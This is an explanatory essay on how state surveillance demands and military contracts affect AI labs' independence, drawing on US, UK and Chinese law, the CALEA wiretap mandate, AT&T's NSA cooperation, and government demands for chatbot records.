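# How close work with state security agencies changes an AI lab's independence

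## What it means for an AI lab to stand between the state and its users

AI labs train large AI models and offer them to the public, businesses and governments. Police forces, intelligence services and armed forces now deal with these companies in several ways. Investigators ask for records of what people typed into a chatbot, militaries buy models for their own operations, and officials take an interest in who else gets to use them. These dealings can all affect a lab's independence, meaning its practical ability to refuse a state demand, set its own rules, speak about the relationship and open itself to outside examination.

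When an American police force wants to read a ChatGPT user's conversations, it files a request with OpenAI through an online portal. Under its published law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company releases content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026.

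A lab can also deal with the state by contract, with no warrant involved. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI lab xAI, according to a letter to the department from Senator Warren's office (2026). The approval covers networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the tier above. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts at the time, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On these networks the government is the user, and nobody without clearance can see what it asks the model to do.

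### Companies as a check on surveillance

The best-developed theory of companies in this position comes from American surveillance law. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein coined the term *surveillance intermediary* for a company that holds communications data and whose cooperation government surveillance depends on. Anderson (2017) printed the abstract of Rozenshtein's draft in *Alan Z. Rozenshtein on Digital Communications and Data Storage Companies* while Rozenshtein was working at the Justice Department.

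The state depends on these companies because their servers hold so much of the information it wants. Samuel (2018), in *The New Writs of Assistance*, wrote that a government that secures their help gains, at least in theory, "the ability to learn almost anything about anyone". This dependence gives the companies some leverage, and Rozenshtein described three ways of using it. A company can insist on procedure by refusing informal requests, complying only as far as the law demands, and suing when it thinks a demand is unlawful. It can design its products to make surveillance harder, as Apple had done before its 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone. It can also rally legislators and the public.

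Rozenshtein's larger claim was that companies can involve the rest of the government. A company that demands a court order brings a judge into a matter the police might have settled alone, and a company that publishes what it sees gives Congress information it can use for oversight. In 2016, for example, Microsoft sued over the government's habit of attaching secrecy orders, often with no end date, to demands for customer data. Hardly anyone outside the government could have known how common these orders were if the company had not complained. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

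Rozenshtein also saw risks in corporate resistance. He thought companies weaken democratic control when their engineering choices stop the government from using powers the law gives it, and he warned that opposing surveillance could win them trust that "may ultimately prove unearned". Boustead (2018), in *Small Towns, Big Companies*, argued that resistance may hinder small and mid-sized police departments most, since they face obstacles to using company data that large departments do not.

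*Cooperation or Resistance?*, a 2018 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argued that the same companies both help and hinder the state, depending on what they stand to gain, and so are not a standing constraint on it. AT&T began copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency (NSA) within days of the programme's start in October 2001. The programme had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and granted the participants retroactive immunity. Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables during the Second World War and continued for thirty years afterwards with no legal basis. A Senate inquiry exposed the arrangement in 1976, but the company started cooperating informally again after the attacks of September 2001.

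The chapter traced such choices to four incentives: current events and public criticism, the technical design of a company's products, its business model, and the differing wishes of corporate and individual customers. Google's conduct in January 2006 illustrates the effect of bad publicity. The company refused a Justice Department subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, and eventually had to hand over only part of what the department wanted. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objection. Google was days away from launching a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to repair its reputation.

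*Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* (2024), a later critique in the Virginia Law Review, drew on 47 interviews with company staff who process search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who write them. The staff cared more about getting the warrants processed than about helping or resisting the police. Investigators often described data in terms that did not match what the company stored, so staff had to guess at the meaning and narrow the request to a manageable size by date, number of accounts or volume of data. They sometimes handed over material that the warrant did not cover, and sometimes left out material that it did. If the same is true of AI labs, a good part of a lab's independence depends on compliance staff the public never hears about. For now, the labs receive few enough demands that a lawyer can read each one. OpenAI's three categories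 for the first half of 2026 add up to 794, while Google and Meta together received more than 230,000 US legal demands in 2022.

Rozenshtein's theory therefore describes what companies can do, and the critics are right that it predicts much less about what they will do. It also fits AI labs imperfectly. A chatbot company ordinarily has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so it is less able than a phone maker to make data inaccessible to itself. Large customers may also influence a lab more than they influenced Google or Facebook in 2018, because one of those customers can be the Department of Defense.

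### Records, capability and access

Surveillance intermediaries hold information, but an AI lab can hold more than that. The wider term *security intermediary* covers any company through which a state obtains security-relevant information, capability, or control over others' access to a technology.

A lab that keeps records of its users is in much the same position as a telephone company. Its customers generate data in their daily lives, the state wants some of it, and the law sets out what the state must show to get it. The interests at stake belong mostly to the customer, who usually does not know about the demand. Rozenshtein's points about insisting on procedure all apply here.

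A lab that supplies capability is closer to a defence contractor. The government wants the model for its own analysts and officers, not users' chat histories. Insisting on procedure gains the lab little, since there is no warrant to scrutinise and no outside customer to notify. The lab can exert influence through the terms of sale or, failing that, by declining to sell. Once the model is running, that influence can be slight. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A respectable argument for such a clause is that elected governments are accountable for military decisions, and a supplier with a veto over those decisions would hold power that voters had not given it.

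A lab that acts as a gatekeeper of access resembles an export licensee, a firm that may sell a sensitive product only to buyers the state has cleared. In this role, the state wants a say in who gets the model, and perhaps in what the model will do for them. It does not want the users' data, and it may not want the model for itself. The burden falls on would-be customers, who may never learn why the lab turned them away.

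One company can hold all three positions at once, and pressure in one can then affect the others. *Cooperation or Resistance?* cites a major telecommunications company that claimed it lost government contracts after refusing, on legal grounds, to work with the NSA following the 2001 attacks. The refusal concerned customer records, but the alleged punishment affected the company's sales. A telephone company that sold nothing to the government could not have been punished this way. Tréguer (2018), in *US Technology Companies and State Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Context*, described a growing hybridisation of public and private actors in national security surveillance. Labs that sell to the military while storing the public's conversations take that mixing a step further.

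### Law, contracts and consent

A state can get what it wants from a lab through legal compulsion, pressure as a customer, or the lab's voluntary cooperation. The lab's freedom to refuse varies greatly among the three.

The rules are most developed for cases where the government compels disclosure. In the United States, the main statute for stored data is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, which sets the legal process the government needs for each type of data. National security demands follow other rules, most of them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a special court that meets in secret. The table runs from ordinary criminal process to national security demands and ends with the one route that involves no compulsion.

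| Instrument | Who decides | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, with no judge's approval beforehand | Basic account details, such as name, payment method and login times |
| Court order under the SCA | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Fuller records about the account, without the content of messages |
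| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Content, which for a lab means prompts and replies |
| National security letter (NSL) | The FBI alone | Limited customer records, usually under a gag order, a legal ban on revealing the demand |
| FISA order | The FISA court, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Access to that target's communications |
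| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under procedures that the FISA court approves for up to a year | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad, with no separate order for each target |
| Emergency disclosure | The company | Communications relating to the emergency |

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents of communications that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less, a limit Congress set with 1980s email in mind. Lawyers still argue about how the old categories apply to chatbots, but Stanford CIS (2026), a law school centre, concluded in an analysis that prompts and replies do need a warrant. In emergencies, the U.S. Code (2010) allows but does not oblige a provider to disclose information when it believes in good faith that a danger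 of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force continue until they run out. A company can challenge a directive before the FISA court, which can hold the company in contempt if it defies an order to comply. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), and as of late November Congress was still fighting over renewal. Without renewal, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target. The directives bind "electronic communication service providers", and one pending bill would narrow that definition, so whether a lab could receive a directive in future depends partly on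 the law's final wording.

Under a contract, the government influences a lab by offering money it can later withdraw, rather than by threatening contempt of court. Much of the reporting on the Pentagon's AI deals suggests that they are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. The safeguards in such an agreement are whatever the parties negotiate, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication. The government can also change the terms it will accept. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford, it accepted the usage restrictions of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in a $200 million contract in July 2025, but a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 then ordered that all contracts include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days.

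Anthropic's resistance led to a threat to designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from government contracts and make Pentagon contractors cut ties with it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objected that ad hoc bargaining was settling questions that belong to Congress. The objection follows from the earlier theory that companies were supposed to constrain surveillance by drawing in legislators and judges, since a lab and a ministry can reach a deal without involving either.

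A lab may also consent to share information or sell its model because its leaders think the cause is good, and they may be right. *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that company data has been indispensable in terrorism and murder cases, and that firms which answer lawful requests quickly give investigators a dependable minimum of help. But consent leaves the fewest traces. The Western Union arrangement rested on a handshake and lasted for decades. Because a warrant comes with a judge, a file and a route of appeal, a company under legal compulsion can in that respect be better protected than one that volunteers.

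### What losing independence would look like

Evidence that a lab has lost independence has to come from cases where it would have chosen differently but could not, or where it has given up the means of choosing differently later. Cooperation alone is not enough, because a company that obeys a valid warrant, or sells to an army it wants to support, may be free to do otherwise.

The obvious measure of a lab's ability to refuse government requests for user data is the share that end without disclosure. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that the company disclosed data in 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests between July and December 2025. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same months, and provided data in both of its content requests and 7 of its 20 non-content requests. These rates are hard to interpret, because a request can also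 fail when the company holds no matching data. OpenAI's emergency figure is small but more informative, because the law leaves the decision to the company in emergencies. It disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests. A lab would show signs of losing its ability to refuse if it released content without a warrant in ordinary cases, dropped a sound legal objection after a threat, or could not afford to leave a contract it wanted to end. The EFF, a digital rights group, asks AI companies to insist on warrants, resist unlawful bulk demands and publish how many requests they receive. It would also be a warning sign if a lab stopped doing any of these.

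Rules are harder to judge, since officials can influence them without issuing any order. In *Content Moderation as Surveillance*, Bloch-Wehba (2023) found that police influence the content rules of online platforms, which makes supposedly private decisions partly public. For a lab, the document to watch is the usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. A revision made after a conversation with an agency could reflect persuasion, so a better test is whether a limit still holds when the government customer wants it gone. On the Lawfare podcast in March 2026, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might in good faith be relying on Pentagon guidelines that the Pentagon can rewrite.

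A gag order is the most visible limit on a lab's freedom to speak. An order that covers a single investigation for a fixed period restricts the lab little. The lab loses much more if it cannot tell users that a whole category of demands exists, or cannot correct a false account of what it does for an agency. A lab may also stay silent because of a confidentiality clause or because it fears losing business, and outsiders cannot distinguish this silence from having nothing to report.

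Outside scrutiny fails when only the lab and the agency can check what either claims. Senator Warren's office complained in its July letter that the Defense Department was telling Congress and the public too little about its use of the models. *Secrecy Surrogates*, a Virginia Law Review article, argues more hopefully that technology companies can provide an additional check on the quality and legality of classified operations, alongside congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers. Staff with clearances may notice things that a committee would miss, but they can act on them only if the company can see how the agency uses its model and is willing to challenge a customer it may not want to lose.

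## Interception built in by law: the record of telephone and internet companies

Telephone companies have the longest experience of building things for the state, though for most of their history the state needed little from them. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the federal appeals judge David Sentelle recalled that police who wanted to hear a suspect's calls used to find the copper wires running into the house. Digital and mobile networks made this much harder, so in October 1994 Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). It obliges carriers to provide *lawful intercept*, a technical facility inside the network that lets the authorities receive a customer's communications.

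The Act required companies to be ready to intercept communications before any order arrived. It gave the police no new right to listen, and they still needed separate legal authority, usually a court order under the wiretap statute of 1968 or under FISA.

### What CALEA requires of a carrier

A carrier's network must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications as they happen, "to the exclusion of any other communications", and do the same for call-identifying information, such as the origin and destination of each call. It must be able to deliver both to government premises, so that agents don't have to sit in the telephone exchange. It must do all this unobtrusively, protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the tap.

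The rule on activation matters most for independence. An interception inside a carrier's switching premises can begin only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and one of the carrier's own staff must start it. The agency therefore cannot start an interception by itself, and someone at the company sees the paperwork first. According to the FCC, the federal communications regulator, a carrier may hire a "trusted third party" to run its intercepts but remains responsible for them. Each carrier also files a security plan with the regulator, which does not make the plan public.

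Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that meets a published standard counts as compliant. The Act bars law enforcement agencies from dictating a specific design or vetoing a new feature. An agency that finds a standard too weak can petition the FCC to set a better one, and the FBI soon did. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the FBI's "punchlist" of nine capabilities missing from the industry's interim standard. The FCC took up the dispute in October 1998 and eventually required carriers to provide six of them. It had already postponed the compliance deadline to June 2000 because carriers could not buy equipment that met the requirements.

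Congress authorised $500 million for changes to equipment carriers had installed by the start of 1995. If the Attorney General declined to pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers pay for changes to newer equipment, and the FCC declined to create a national surcharge that would let them recover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. A carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". If the FCC agrees, the government must either pay the extra cost or treat the carrier as compliant.

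CALEA has substantial exemptions. It does not apply to private networks or to "information services", which include storing, processing and retrieving information. A carrier also does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. A company could therefore sell encryption that it had no key to, and the police could not use CALEA to prevent the sale.

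### The extension to the internet

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephony. Congress had written the law to let the FCC treat a company as a carrier if the company switches or transmits communications, its service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, and the public interest favours including it.

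In its order *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the FCC interpreted the second condition broadly. A service met it by replacing a significant function that the telephone line had once performed for an individual subscriber, such as dial-up internet access, even if the service was not widely used. The FCC also treated parts of a single service separately, so that CALEA covered sending an email, for example, but not storing it. Providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to *VoIP and Broadband Internet Access Providers Face Approaching Compliance Deadlines Under CALEA* (2007), a reminder from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine to its clients.

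Universities and other groups sued, arguing that broadband was an information service and so exempt. Their textual argument was good, because the FCC had itself classified broadband that way under a different statute with a nearly identical definition. Sentelle upheld the order for a divided court in June 2006, reasoning that CALEA was a law-enforcement statute and that the FCC's reading of it was reasonable. The dissenting judge, Harry Edwards, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Act's main sponsor, said the ruling stretched a law meant for the telephones of 1994.

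The duty to build in interception thus spread to a new industry without a vote in Congress, and companies that had relied on the exemption for a decade found that it covered much less than they had thought. A regulator might find such an extension harder today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the doctrine of deference to agencies on which the 2006 ruling rested.

### Cooperation beyond the mandate

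The surveillance that AT&T helped with after September 2001 was much broader than the tap on one subscriber that CALEA describes. The public learned how it worked mainly from one technician, Mark Klein. Frontline's *Mark Klein*, an interview recorded in January 2007, describes what he saw at AT&T's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. An NSA representative visited Klein's office in 2002, and soon afterwards AT&T built a locked room, 641A, on the sixth floor of the Folsom Street building. The only employee allowed in was a member of management with an NSA clearance.

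Klein later took over the internet equipment one floor up and found wiring documents that showed what the room was for. In February 2003 AT&T had cut into 16 high-speed links between its network and those of other companies. A splitter copied everything that crossed them and sent the copy down to the room, where the equipment included a machine designed to sift large volumes of traffic. Because the links also carried other networks' traffic, the copy included data from people who had never been AT&T customers. ABC News' *Big Brother Spying on Americans' Internet Data?* reports that Klein estimated there were 15 to 20 such sites, based on the documents and what colleagues told him.

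This arrangement resembled a CALEA tap only in that an AT&T employee was involved. The splitter did not isolate any individual's communications, and the employee's clearance separated him from the colleagues who would normally have maintained the equipment. Klein's evidence is limited because he spent about two minutes in the room and could not see what the machines selected or what the NSA kept. AT&T said the law did not permit it to comment, and that it gave customer information to agencies only as the law specifically authorised.

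Klein took the documents to the EFF in January 2006. The group's executive director, Cohn, recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that until then, industry contacts had told the group about mass surveillance but refused to go on the record. The EFF sued AT&T at the end of the month on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers, and in July a judge refused to dismiss the case. Dozens of similar suits followed against AT&T, Verizon and others.

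Congress ended customers' lawsuits against telephone companies with the immunity provision of July 2008. As the Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) explains, a court must dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies any one of five things. Three concern assistance under a court order or another recognised legal instrument. The fourth, written for the programme that began after the September 2001 attacks, is that the company received a written request saying that the President had authorised the activity and that somebody had determined it to be lawful. The fifth is that the company never helped. A judge checks whether substantial evidence supports the certificate, but if the Attorney General declares the material secret, the judge cannot reveal which of the five applied. Customers could therefore lose their case without learning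 whether their telephone company had helped the agency.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the provision in December 2011, in an appeal covering 33 suits, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. People could still in principle sue the government, but those claims later failed too, because of secrecy.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had defended immunity on practical grounds, fearing that firms facing years of litigation "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". This is partly fair, because a company that receives a written assurance from the Attorney General cannot inspect the classified legal opinion behind it, and the officials who gave the assurance are better placed to answer for it. But the threat of customer lawsuits is also one of the few commercial reasons a company has to insist on a valid order. The 2008 law covered only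 the past programme and the recognised legal instruments, so it did not protect companies that later helped without such an instrument, though it showed that Congress might grant immunity retrospectively.

### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a large telephone company based in Denver, apparently refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. It is the best-known example behind the claim in *Cooperation or Resistance?* that a firm could lose government contracts for refusing the agency. USA Today reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over their customers' call records and that Qwest had declined. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, said Nacchio had refused because the NSA produced no warrant or other legal process.

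The allegation about contracts surfaced in Nacchio's criminal case. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares while knowing that Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. He argued in his defence that he had expected lucrative classified contracts to make up the shortfall. Court papers unsealed that October also contained the claim that the NSA had made an improper request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, and that Qwest lost work with the agency after refusing.

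The claim of retaliation remains disputed for good reasons. It came from a defendant with an obvious interest in it, the jury did not hear the classified evidence, and the published papers are heavily redacted. A company can also lose a contract because a competitor made a better bid. The date raises further doubt, since it falls seven months before the attacks that the government gave as the reason for its programme. But the agency never published the records that could settle the question. The evidence for the refusal is stronger than the evidence for retaliation. The refusal suggests that a carrier could ask for legal process and survive without supplying the requested records, though nobody can say whether it lost contracts as a result.

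### When intruders use the facility

Security engineers have long objected that a facility built for the police will also attract spies and criminals. Two well-documented cases support this objection in different ways.

From around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several senior ministers. Two computer scientists, Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, later reconstructed the method. A routine update from Ericsson, which made Vodafone's exchanges, had installed functions for lawful wiretapping, but Vodafone had not bought the management software that operators use to order and log taps. The intruders planted their own software to switch on the wiretapping functions, and the exchanges sent copies of the calls to a set of prepaid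 phones. Because the management software was missing, nothing recorded the taps.

Ericsson found the rogue software in March 2005 while investigating a fault with text messages. Vodafone removed it within days, which destroyed the best chance of tracing whoever was listening. The Greek public heard about the affair only in February 2006, and a regulator fined Vodafone €76 million that December. The interception facility was more dangerous because it was dormant, since a company is unlikely to monitor a function it does not use.

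In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other American carriers in a campaign that Microsoft's analysts named Salt Typhoon. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed the main points in November. The hackers had stolen large numbers of call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of tapped numbers to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American carriers as victims, and in August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached about 80 countries.

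The Salt Typhoon break-in is weaker evidence against lawful intercept than some accounts imply. The hackers got in largely through routers and other ordinary equipment, and they would have taken call records from these networks even if CALEA had never existed. The wiretap systems made the break-in worse but did not cause it. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted CALEA's rule on activating wiretaps as a general duty to secure networks against unlawful access, but a new majority reversed that decision in November. American carriers still have to maintain wiretap systems under CALEA, but they no longer have the broader duty to secure the networks around them.

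### Orders to change the product

CALEA leaves design to the companies, and officials who wanted a say in encryption sought it by other means. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption module for telephones that would let federal agencies recover the keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the mechanism the next year, and the plan had effectively failed by 1996, as The National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) recounts.

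In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to help it unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode, and a judge ordered Apple to write software that disabled this protection. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple, which had already handed over the data it held, refused. It argued that the government was forcing its engineers to weaken a product that other customers relied on.

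The FBI's reply had some merit. It had a warrant, the phone's owner (the attacker's employer) consented to the search, and the order concerned a single device. But in March 2016 the FBI bought a way into the phone from an outside party and dropped the case before a court ruled on Apple's objections. While the case was pending, a judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered the duties of technology companies when it passed CALEA and had not imposed this one. That ruling did not bind other courts. Apple never had to comply, but the law is still unclear on whether an American court can make a company rewrite its own security.

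In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister to give a telecommunications operator a *technical capability notice*, which requires it to maintain the means of complying with future warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the authorities still need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data. The operator may not reveal that it has received a notice unless the minister permits it. A 2024 amendment also lets the government require operators to tell it in advance about product changes that could affect its access.

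In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice. The notice reportedly applied to users outside Britain as well and concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British customers on 21 February 2025, saying it would never build a backdoor. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret.

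American officials also objected, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users' backups. Apple said it still could not offer the feature to new users in Britain. Because the Act forbids Apple to discuss a notice, its public statements cannot show whether the second one remains in force.

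By withdrawing the feature, Apple avoided building a way around its own encryption, but British customers who had not already turned it on could no longer get its protection. Apple holds the keys to their ordinary backups and can hand the backups over under a warrant. A company can sometimes refuse to build what a government asks for and still give it much of what it wanted.

### China's general duty to assist

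American and British law specify what a company must be able to do, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 mentions no particular type of company, technology or data. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help.

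An article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the United States, where compulsion is selective and companies may resist or attach conditions. The difference is real, but the text of the law alone is a poor guide to practice. Its phrase "in accordance with the law" may limit some requests, and it allows people to report officials who abuse their powers, but it gives companies no hearing before an independent judge to contest a request. Outsiders also have little evidence of how often agencies invoke the law, since the firms must keep quiet.

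The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China's AI firms depend on skilled engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and that heavy-handed control could deprive them of all three. Beijing therefore has its own reasons for restraint, which gives the leading Chinese labs some bargaining power but no right to refuse the government's demands.

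### What the same duty would mean for an AI lab

CALEA as it stands probably does not cover chatbots. The Act exempts information services, which it defines as those offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information, among other things, and that fits a chatbot fairly well. A lab that answers prompts also does not carry messages between people in place of a telephone line. If it offered calls to ordinary phone numbers over its own service, the FCC's rule on internet telephony might apply to that part of the business. Section 702 has a separate, wider definition of a provider.

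The wiretap statute already lets a judge order a provider to give police technical assistance in an individual case. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit limited this power. The FBI had used a car's built-in assistance system to listen to conversations inside the vehicle, and the court ruled that the company did not have to help, because the tap stopped the system from working in an emergency. A home voice assistant could raise much the same question.

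Live access to conversations would be the simplest form of standing mandate to build. The lab already handles each prompt in readable form, so it could copy one account's prompts and replies to an agency as they came in. This might help investigators only modestly, because a warrant for stored chats produces the same text a little later. Live access would help more if the user had deleted the chats or a crime was about to happen.

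Requiring searchable logs would go well beyond CALEA, which obliges a carrier to isolate a known subscriber's communications but not to record everyone else's. A lab would have to keep and index its users' conversations so that an agency could search for a phrase across millions of accounts. The lab could then no longer delete data that nobody needs, which is one of the simplest protections it can offer.

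An interception facility that copies an AI agent's activity would be the hardest to confine to its target. An agent may read its user's email, open shared documents and make purchases, so its records contain much of other people's private business. This would make it difficult to satisfy CALEA's requirement to exclude communications not authorized for interception. The security risk could also be greater than with a telephone tap, because an intruder who obtained the agent's login credentials along with its records might be able to act in the user's name as well as monitor them.

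No American bill appears to impose a duty of this kind on AI labs. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models for 30 days before release, but that access concerns what a model can do, not what its users type. Broader measures in Britain and Canada come closer. British law defines a telecommunications operator loosely enough that the term might cover a chatbot company. Canada's Bill C-2, as introduced in June 2025, would have let the government require interception capabilities from providers of electronic services, which it defined to include processing information in electronic form.

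A lab could have reasons to prefer a statute to informal requests. CALEA specifies what a carrier must provide, binds its competitors equally and requires a carrier employee to activate each wiretap. A lab with similar rules could point to them when an official asked for more. But AT&T had all of these protections in 2003 and built Room 641A anyway. The rules help a company that wants to refuse, but they do little to protect customers when the company is willing to cooperate.

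The comparison with telephones is also imperfect. CALEA's supporters could say it preserved an ability the police had held for decades, but a mandate on labs would create a new power, because no agency has ever had a live feed of people drafting letters, asking about symptoms or thinking through a problem on their own. Investigators might answer that a suspect who once telephoned an accomplice may now ask a model for help, so wiretaps miss some of the evidence they used to catch. That is plausible for some crimes, but it would justify access to a suspect's account more readily than searches across everyone's.

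Unlike a telephone network, an AI lab also supplies one side of the conversation. An agency with enough influence could ask for a model that questions a suspect, or that quietly gives one user worse answers. CALEA does not address this, because no telephone exchange could do it. The nearest precedent is the order for Apple to alter its own product for use against a customer.

People can download some capable models and run them on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts. An interception mandate would not reach these users, just as CALEA does not reach messages that the carrier cannot decrypt. Police could still use it to catch many careless criminals, but the burden would fall mainly on labs that host their own models and on their ordinary customers.

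## Government demands for chat records

No American law requires a lab to build an interception facility, but investigators can already demand whatever data the lab has stored. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, academics and campaigners about what that data can include. A lab may keep account details, prompts, whole conversation histories and inferences about the user drawn from them. An AI agent may also have access to workplace messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials.

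The table applies the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to each kind of record. The first row follows directly from the Act's text. The other rows give the most likely reading, because no court appears to have settled those questions.

| What the lab holds | Process the government probably needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times, IP addresses | Subpoena | The Act lists these as basic account records |
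| Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Warrant | They are the substance of what the user sent and received |
| Memory, the facts a chatbot saves about a user for later conversations | Warrant | It mostly restates what the user wrote |
| Traits the lab infers, such as an estimated age | Court order or warrant | The lab could call them its own business records, though they come from the user's chats |
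| Agent logs | Warrant for what the agent read or wrote, court order for which services it contacted and when | The logs mix content with routine records |
| Connected accounts | Warrant for any copies the lab has stored | Material that stays with another company requires a separate demand to that company |

Investigators can also have records preserved before they obtain any of these orders. Under its current policy, OpenAI preserves a user's data for up to 90 days at an agency's request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. No judge has to approve the request. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that neither the delete button nor the temporary-chat setting removes a chat from the preserved copy.

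### Whether a prompt counts as "contents"

Most of the table depends on whether typing to a chatbot counts as a communication. The SCA covers companies that let users send and receive electronic communications, and companies that store or process data for the public. It defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A prosecutor could argue that a person alone with a chatbot is not communicating with anyone.

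Richard Salgado, a former Google lawyer, and Stephanie Pell of the Brookings Institution answered this objection in a 2026 paper on the SCA. They argued from the Act's legislative history that Congress meant to protect people who upload data for their own use, whether to store it or to have a computer process it, so an electronic communication need not involve a second person. They conclude, in a passage that appears in Stanford course slides, that a prompt asking an AI service to generate text or images qualifies as "contents" under the Act.

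Riana Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* reaches the same conclusion from how courts treat websites. A website visitor exchanges data with a server, and judges have readily called that exchange an electronic communication for more than twenty years. They have disagreed more about which parts of it are contents, but search queries and entries in online forms have qualified. A prompt closely resembles both. Pfefferkorn thinks the model's reply qualifies just as easily, since it also conveys the substance of the exchange.

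The lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but acknowledged that a judge might rule otherwise because its definitions are outdated. Under one of these definitions, the Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the provider may not read it for purposes beyond storage and processing. A lab whose terms let it train new models on its users' chats might fail that condition, though it could still qualify as a communications provider.

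The SCA restricts both what the government may demand from a covered company and what the company may volunteer. If a court decided that the SCA did not apply to a lab's chats, the police could try to get them with a subpoena, and the lab could also hand them over voluntarily. The Constitution might still exclude evidence obtained by subpoena, but it does little to stop a company from volunteering chats.

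Even where the SCA applies, its remedies are weak. A defendant cannot have evidence thrown out merely because investigators broke the statute. Salgado and Pell want Congress to add that remedy, give providers a clearer role in raising objections, and give users better notice of demands.

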